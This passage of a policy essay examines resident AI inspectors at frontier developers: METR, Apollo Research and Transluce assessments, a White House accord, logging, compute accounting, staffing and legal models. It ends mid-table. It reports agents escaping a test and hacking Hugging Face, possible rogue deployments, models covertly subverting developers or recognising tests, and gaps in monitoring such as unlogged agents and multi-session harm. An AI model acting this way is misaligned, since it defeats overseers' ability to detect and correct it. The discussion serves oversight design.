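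### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The evaluator looked for harmful behaviour that the system would miss and found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. METR thought at least one weakness would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for placing evaluators inside companies. But one person could cover only part of the monitoring system.

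Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a broader METR exercise from mid-February to mid-March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

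Any of the four companies could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It was slow to challenge redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central. New York Fed examiners at Goldman Sachs similarly worried about losing the bank's cooperation, but the public learned of this worry from secret recordings, whereas METR published its own account.

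The second assessment on a company's premises took place after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They asked for a fuller set of records when the first had gaps.

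According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A resident who already knew OpenAI's systems could have started sooner and might have known which records to ask for.

### Pledges, conditions and an accord

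In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, so that outsiders could check whether it followed its stated safety practices. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

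Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- The evaluator has full editorial control. The company does not own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and does not make any payment depend on what it finds.
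- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with the company and with each other.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy or security.
- The company may not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding is secure enough to survive them.
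- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The White House asked for less in the two-page Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI), which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord created no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company could probably satisfy the accord with an ordinary audit, without giving anyone a desk or an employee's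 access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it could not publish some information relevant to its safety work because it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that information and publish their conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, said that METR's team had six members, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic had no veto over the team's published risk analysis.

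The lack of a veto was an improvement on an earlier agreement, under which Anthropic could block or redact METR's review of another part of its August risk report. For that review, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

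In its first large assessment with deeper access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12 and held about 15 interviews, according to a summary of METR's report in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or three times.

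METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly what is missing but have to take much of the argument on trust.

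METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This suggests that evaluators at Anthropic can criticize the company, though a single disagreement cannot show how it would react to a seriously damaging finding.

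Google's known arrangements are looser. It took part in METR's exercise in early 2026 and signed the accord, but it does not appear to have announced a team of evaluators with the same access as employees.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, each with its own subject. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI would notice them. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

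Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Its work may be useful, but its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

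The newer assessments involve much more work than the first two. The last column below assumes that everyone works full time, five days a week, except during the six-day investigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of Apollo's project.

| Assessment in 2026 | People | Length | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
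| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | 3 | 6 days | 18 |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 140 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | 6 | 4 months | About 520 |

The NRC plans about 156 eight-hour days of baseline inspection a year at a typical nuclear site. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic nearly matched that, and Apollo Research's project should far exceed it. Both are much smaller than the OCC's teams at large banks, but they suggest that evaluators can find enough people to seriously assess at least one subject.

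### The terms beside a resident inspector's

These evaluators have a much weaker legal position than a resident inspector. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in detail, and Apollo Research has published some of its own terms. The table compares both sets of terms with the position of an NRC resident inspector.

| Question | OpenAI's agreements | NRC resident inspector |
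|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector? | OpenAI picks the organization and must approve each Transluce employee | The NRC |
| What can the inspector examine? | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Anything related to the licence, with access like an employee's |
| How long does it last? | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | As long as the plant runs, with a change of inspector every few years |
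| Can the inspector question staff? | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved | Yes, and the plant may not punish them for raising concerns |
| Who controls redactions? | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other private information | The NRC |
| What can the public read? | The evaluator's report, but from Transluce nothing on internal-only models | Quarterly inspection reports |
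| Where can a dispute go? | To OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | To NRC officials, who can order a shutdown |
| What if the firm refuses? | The evaluator can disclose the refusal | Fines, or suspension or loss of the licence |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because seeing models before release is a main reason for evaluators to work inside the company. Transluce will get access to at least one internal-only model. The board's safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released.

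The limits on talking to staff may matter even more. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager would probably say nothing. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has a private office for such conversations. Weeks before the agreements, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings had exposed the risks of self-policing.

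Apollo Research is also not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having gossip published about it, but lets the company delay the publication of accurate information. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

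Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

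OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with short projects but a weaker reason to restrict conversations, since Anthropic had already promised METR access close to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether these limits are temporary.

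### Continuous access and quarterly reports

Charnock and colleagues go further, recommending that evaluators continuously examine at least three things: how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Companies change their models and internal systems so often that a one-off review soon goes out of date. Where continuous access is not yet possible, they accept repeated reviews of flexible length as a stopgap, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

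Under this plan, evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any earlier recommendations the company had not yet addressed. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious disputes would go to the board and, as the system matured, to the government if nothing else had worked.

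A quarterly report seems feasible, since METR published its assessment a week after finishing eleven weeks at Anthropic. At the same staffing level, covering three subjects would take seven or eight full-time people per company, but few organizations are qualified to do this work.

Companies also have reasons to hesitate. An evaluator might overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor, so the paper suggests cooling-off periods, company-owned devices, and limits on what evaluators can take away. A court could force evaluators to hand over their records. As long as participation is voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. The paper also mentions clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but they would also let it withhold the reports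 that the public most needs.

### Auditors first, standards later

On December 3 the White House published deadlines for the accord. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, when they also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

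The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. They will also choose and presumably pay the auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. METR and Transluce have avoided part of this problem by refusing payment for their assessments, though it is unclear how many auditors could afford to do the same.

Better standards may be hard to write. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face incident, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass them. An auditor hired this December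 could probably check whether a company follows its own safety controls, but not whether those controls are good enough.

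## What a resident could observe in a company that works in code and the cloud

A nuclear inspector can stand in a control room, a bank examiner can read a ledger, and a meat inspector can turn over a carcass, but an inspector walking around an AI company's office would mostly see people typing. The important work happens on computers that may be hundreds of miles away, and software does a growing share of it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August and found that AI was helping them get a lot more done and take on tasks outside their usual expertise. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models were producing most of the code at major AI companies.

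Engineers may not know the details of code that an agent wrote for them. An inspector might therefore learn less from questioning staff than one at a power plant does, and would need to rely more on records.

### What would replace the control room

Seven kinds of record seem most useful.

| Record | What it could reveal | Who controls it | How it could be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs and computing use | Whether a much more capable model is on the way | The developer, and a cloud provider if the developer rents its chips | Runs under another project's name, or on chips rented elsewhere |
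| Model versions | Abilities and misbehaviour long before release | The developer | Deleted versions, or a saved copy that differs from the one in use |
| Test results | What a model can do, and how hard the company tried to make it fail | The team that ran the tests | Missing failed tests, or a model that recognized the test |
| Logs of internal AI agents | What agents did to the company's own systems | The developer, whose software writes the logs | Agents outside the logging system, or early deletion |
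| Incident reports | Known failures and how quickly the company fixed them | Managers who decide what counts as an incident | Near misses that nobody reported |
| Release decisions | Who knew about a risk and accepted it | Senior executives | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Meetings and staff messages | Disagreements, deadlines and pressure | Everyone who takes part | Private messaging apps and talk in corridors |

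Records of computing use are the closest thing to a ledger, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks and somebody has to pay for them. An inspector could balance them much as the IAEA balances plutonium:

*Computing unaccounted for = chip-hours available − training − internal use − customers' use − idle time*

A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 1% is unaccounted for, that equals 1,000 chips running all month, probably too few to train a frontier model but enough to run many agents. The inspector can check the developer's figures against the cloud provider's bills if the chips are rented, or more crudely against the electricity meter if the developer owns them.

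METR has already seen records like these at Anthropic. Its description of that access, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists figures on each main stage of training, the computing each stage used, test scores for internal models, and the company's forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, so inspectors could use it but probably not publish it.

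The nearest equivalent of the carcass is the checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model still in internal use might also try to corrupt its successor. An inspector who could test checkpoints might notice such behaviour in time.

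A meat inspector examines the same carcass that the plant sells, whereas an AI inspector might test one copy of a model while the company runs another. The inspector could check whether the copies match by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Even identical copies can behave differently if the company gives them different instructions or tools, so the inspector would have to check those too. OpenAI's outside assessors may see some checkpoints, according to Mowshowitz, but a resident would want a full list of them to choose from.

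### Why summaries are not enough

A company's account of its own test results can be defensible and still leave out something important. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less sure in a private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

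Some results are weak evidence even when reported in full. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model, and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. An inspector should therefore see the raw results and a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned.

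Incident reports have a similar weakness, since the company decides what to report. An inspector could instead look for odd events in the logs and ask why nobody had written them up. Nuclear residents do something like this when they read a plant's corrective-action records. For release decisions, an inspector could usefully compare the date when someone first raised a risk with the date when executives approved the model.

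Staff messages are the most likely place to find worries that never reached a report. Banks forbid employees to discuss work on personal messaging services, partly so that supervisors can read the conversations later. The same rule at AI companies would make the record more complete, but employees will write less if they know an inspector can read their messages.

### A desk or a login

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants each company to host a few outside evaluators at all times. They would join its Slack (an office messaging service), sit in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask executives for meetings. Leicht argues that evaluators should watch the company as well as its models, because many of the worst risks come from institutional decisions, such as how to set up a training run, and the time to intervene may come long before there is a product to test.

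Only informal conversation requires the inspector to be in the building. It could still be valuable, because an employee might mention over lunch that a team had switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, which the inspector would not otherwise have known to check. Similarly, a log that seems to show an agent stealing passwords may record a deliberate test, which a colleague at the next desk could quickly explain.

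How much staff tell inspectors over lunch depends on who the inspectors are. Leicht expects that a Slack channel would go quiet if government security experts joined it, and that staff would speak more freely to evaluators they already know. Leicht concedes that this familiarity makes evaluators less likely to confront their hosts.

Security is a stronger reason to give inspectors a desk on site. A developer has good reason to keep the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up a trained model) inaccessible from outside its own network. An inspector could examine them on a company machine and leave with only notes. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Amodei's September pledge offered evaluators desks, badges, and access to training and safety procedures.

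In most other respects, a frontier developer resembles a bank more than a nuclear plant. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has to be near a pump to see it leak, but a bank examiner can read almost everything a bank produces remotely, as British supervisors mostly do. A resident in a developer's San Francisco office can observe a rented data centre in another state no better than a regulator in Washington can. AI agents also work through the night at every site at once. Remote access can cover all of this work, and it lets a regulator compare several companies.

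Remote access has to reach the company's live systems. If inspectors can see only a folder that the company fills, they are relying on the company's self-reporting. They also need to know how to use what they see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

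The best arrangement is probably remote read access for routine work, with regular days on the premises for interviews, secure systems and the aftermath of incidents. The New York Fed's teams spent about 55% of their hours at the firm in 2014, which seems a sensible starting point. A permanent desk would be worth having mainly for conversations with employees, who would need to be free to talk.

### Ninety to 120 people

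The Federal Reserve's teams at the largest US banks had about 15 to 20 people each in 2014. The New York Fed's average of 12 covered a wider group of firms. Teams of 15 to 20 at six AI developers would require 90 to 120 people in total. The table compares this estimate with those based on other starting points.

| Basis for the estimate | People per developer | People for six developers |
|---|---|---|
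| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Federal Reserve teams at the largest banks, 2014 | 15 to 20 | 90 to 120 |
| OCC average at large banks, 2018 | 36 | 216 |
| US medical-device regulation, scaled to the AI industry | 17 to 33 | 100 to 200 |
| US aviation regulation, scaled to the AI industry | 100 to 150 | 600 to 900 |

The last two rows come from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares how nine industries organize audits. It concludes that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

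They scaled each regulator's staff to the revenue of the US AI industry, then about $25 billion, and they call the results rough. For example, about 40 people oversee cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and scaling raises that number to between 1,250 and 2,000. The AI industry has grown since 2024, so the same method would now give larger numbers, but a company does not need twice as many inspectors just because its sales have doubled. The number of companies and the complexity of their work are better guides to how many inspectors are needed.

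A total of 90 to 120 therefore looks low but not unreasonable if the teams mostly watch and ask questions. They would soon run out of people if they also had to run tests. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, which is most of a team.

### Half a percent of the logs

These teams could read very few of the agents' logs. In January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts, about 758 each, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (METR, 2026). At that rate, a developer with 2,000 technical employees would produce about 1.5 million transcripts a month.

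A team of 18 inspectors who did nothing but read 20 transcripts each per day would read 7,560 in a month with 21 working days, or about 0.5% of METR's count. The true share would be lower, because inspectors have other work and the count left out chat tools and other companies' coding agents.

A random sample of that size is good for measuring common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour. If 150 of the 1.5 million transcripts showed an agent doing something seriously wrong, the team would have about a 53% chance of reading at least one of them. If there were only ten, the chance would be about 5%. Inspectors would therefore need software to choose which transcripts to read.

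METR's study gives some idea of how hard that is, although it measured how much time agents saved, not misbehaviour. One AI model summarized the long transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the second model against, and the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of those. The second model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also read each session separately, so it didn't account for later sessions undoing earlier work. An inspector's software with the same limitation would miss an agent that spread a harmful task over several sessions.

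False alarms would be a problem too. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of transcripts, it would produce about 15,000 false alarms a month, twice as many as the whole team could read. It would also have to rank the flagged transcripts so that the worst cases came first. Inspectors could test how much the software missed by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour and counting how many it flagged.

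The software should also have other records to check transcripts against. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session and compared its labels with automatically recorded data. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. Inspectors could similarly compare an agent's description of its work with the commands it ran.

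But both of those records belong to the developer, and neither would show an agent that nobody logged. The computing accounts might show one. If a cluster of chips was busy all weekend and there is no logged work to explain it, an inspector has a good reason to visit.

### Inspecting without an agreed measure

The NRC can estimate how much a faulty pump raises the chance of reactor core damage. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so a critic could reasonably ask what standard the residents would inspect against.

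Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

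One clear case in the internal logs would disprove the third claim, even if people disagree about how to measure risk in general. Proving the claim would require searching nearly all the logs.

Meat plants work similarly, since each one writes the hazard plan that inspectors hold it to. The drawback is that a cautious developer can comply by promising very little. A regulator with teams at several developers could at least ask why one promises less than the others.

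Even with good access, experts may disagree about what the evidence means. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. METR could still tell that a small survey did not support the conclusion Anthropic had drawn from it. Inspectors can do a lot of this useful work before anyone agrees on how to measure safety.

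### Progress faster than any review

METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which Bot Mutiny reported as roughly two years of earlier progress in one. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

At that pace, a review can be out of date by the time it is published. METR published its assessment of the risk from Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, about 16 weeks later. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic advanced as far in those 16 weeks as it previously would have in seven months.

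This is a serious objection to periodic reviews but a weaker one to residents, who could learn about a new model within days. But it means residents need someone to call who can act quickly.

### Pay, secrets and scope

A government inspector would earn far less than the company's engineers. Wills replies that an agency can offer talented people real authority over decisions and a chance to serve the public. Higher pay would also be affordable. At $1 million each, 120 inspectors would cost $120 million a year, or about 2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire.

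Finding enough independent people may be harder than paying them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A government agency would recruit from much the same small community, so it would need the usual safeguards against capture from the start.

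Inspectors would also be attractive targets for spies and hackers. At a company with 2,000 technical employees, a team of 20 inspectors would add 1% to the number of people with access, and the company could log everything they open. The greater danger is a regulator's office that holds the secrets of six rivals in one place. Keeping each company's material on its own premises would reduce that danger but make it harder to compare companies.

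Wills warns that the mandate could gradually widen, and demand for the records would encourage this. Training data would interest anyone with a copyright claim, and logs of customers' conversations would interest the police and privacy regulators. Each request might be reasonable, but answering all of them would leave supervisors less time for the most serious risks. Wills would confine supervisors to those risks and leave the rest to other regulators.

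Finally, a developer could move sensitive work to a subsidiary, a contractor or a friendly start-up that has no residents. A small project would be hard to trace, but a frontier training run would be easier because it needs many chips. Inspectors who followed the developer's computing, spending and senior researchers would probably notice a large move. They could do little about it unless their right of access extended to the new location.

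## Who would employ resident AI inspectors, and under what law

No American or European law appears to give officials a right to be stationed at an AI developer. Existing laws mostly require developers to write documents and hand them over.

### What developers already have to do

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit. In the European Union, the Commission can request information from a developer and evaluate its models.

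*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state laws do not ensure that a framework is adequate.

### A ban on unsupervised training

Peter Wills's proposal comes closest to the licences that put inspectors in nuclear plants. Under it, Congress would ban training above a certain scale, except by developers that submit to supervision. A government agency would hire the supervisors and could dismiss them. The agency could also delay a product. The law would still need a source of money, and the obvious one is fees on developers.

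The main advantage is that supervisors could learn of a dangerous capability while the company could still change course. The ban also secures access for inspectors, because a developer that shut them out would have to stop training.

A known weakness of the nuclear precedent is that an agency may hesitate to use so strong a power. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse and then dropped it. A halt to training might be easier to order than a reactor shutdown, though, because the company's existing models would keep running and its customers would lose little at first. The company would still fall further behind its rivals each week.

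Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, would regulate the company as a whole, because much of the risk comes from how it trains, secures and uses its models. This would mainly determine which companies need an inspector. Recent proposals combine a test for the company with a test for its models. The inspectors could be government or private examiners, and Congress would still have to decide who paid them and who could stop training.

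| Proposal | Computing used to train a model | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's plan | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (duty to hire a verifier) | More than 10²⁶ | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
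| Industry body modelled on FINRA | At least 10²⁶ | No minimum |

The closest precedent is the supervision of bank holding companies, where a size threshold kept Silicon Valley Bank from getting a dedicated supervisory team until the bank's problems were well advanced. All four AI proposals might also miss a rich developer that learned to do more with less computing, because their first test is whether a company has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. ARI would have the regulator adjust this computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

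### Examiners on the government's payroll

ARI wants federal employees to do all the examining at first, with one group testing models and another examining each company's safety practices. The second group would be modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Tests can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, and the examiners can find out whether the company ever ran the test.

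Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private firms might later help with the first task, but the government would never delegate the second. ARI calls for dedicated funding without naming the source. Examiners would have to rotate, and the law would restrict them from moving to or from jobs at the companies they examine.

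In an emergency, named senior officials could halt training, internal use or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI's best argument is that no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, so only the government could start now with real authority. The weakness of the Federal Reserve's teams is that they act slowly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. The 72-hour order would not have helped there, because many moderately worrying findings do not amount to evidence of imminent harm. ARI's better answer is to require each framework to state in advance when development must stop, and to pause work while the two sides dispute whether a safeguard is good enough, so that any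 delay would hold back the developer.

### Verifiers whom the developer hires

Two texts from the House of Representatives rely on private inspectors. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have the director of the federal AI testing centre license "independent verification organizations". Obernolte's later bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the licensing to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department and sets out the process in more detail:

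1. A verifier applies for a licence, shows that it is independent of the AI industry and submits its methods for approval.
2. Each very large developer chooses a licensed verifier and hires it for continuing assessment, including of models the company uses only internally.
3. The developer must promptly provide the unredacted records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needs.
4. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.

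The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict, but also a reason to report every conceivable fault, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

Private firms can pay market salaries and grow faster than an agency. ARI itself expects the government to run short of staff as developers and models multiply. The June draft would let the testing centre pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary, which is high for a civil servant but far below what AI companies offer.

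The closest precedent is Gujarat's old system of pollution audits, in which auditors reported false readings. Boeing's designees are another, though they work for the firm itself. The FRONTIER Act forbids making payment depend on the result of a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its framework, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. ARI's plan for a mature market copies more of the reforms that worked in Gujarat. Each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, the government would assign a second, and fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls.

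The FRONTIER Act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement and pays a fee. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to pass a safety test. The penalty for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about 0.1% of yearly AI spending at the smallest company that would need a verifier. Breaches of the reporting duties could cost up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

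Under the bill, a developer can protect its secrets by requiring the yearly auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, so some auditors may work on site.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all backed something similar for AI. The paper works out the details.

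Under Thomas's proposal, every American frontier developer would have to belong to a body whose own staff would audit data selection, training and monitoring. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. Staff would report to a board on which independent members outnumbered industry members by two or three. The body could impose extra tests or stricter monitoring, while a federal supervisor would keep the power to suspend a released model or levy large fines. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer had much influence over its budget.

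Thomas argues that a private inspection body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow for civil servants, and would have some protection from politics. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the members of a private board.

The arguments about pay and protection from politics are both weaker than they look. Thomas writes that Congress has never granted the advantages a direct regulator might in theory have, such as special pay and industry funding. But the OCC already has both, although nobody there earns close to $1 million. The protection from politics is also only partial, since the federal supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new board members.

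FINRA's weakness is its dependence on the industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. Even a majority of public members may not be enough if their interests shift over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would fund the writing of standards entirely with money from outside the industry, and would tie companies' funding and model access together in multi-year agreements so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

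The four candidates for employer differ as follows.

| | Who hires and dismisses | Who pays | What the inspector may demand | Who can halt training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
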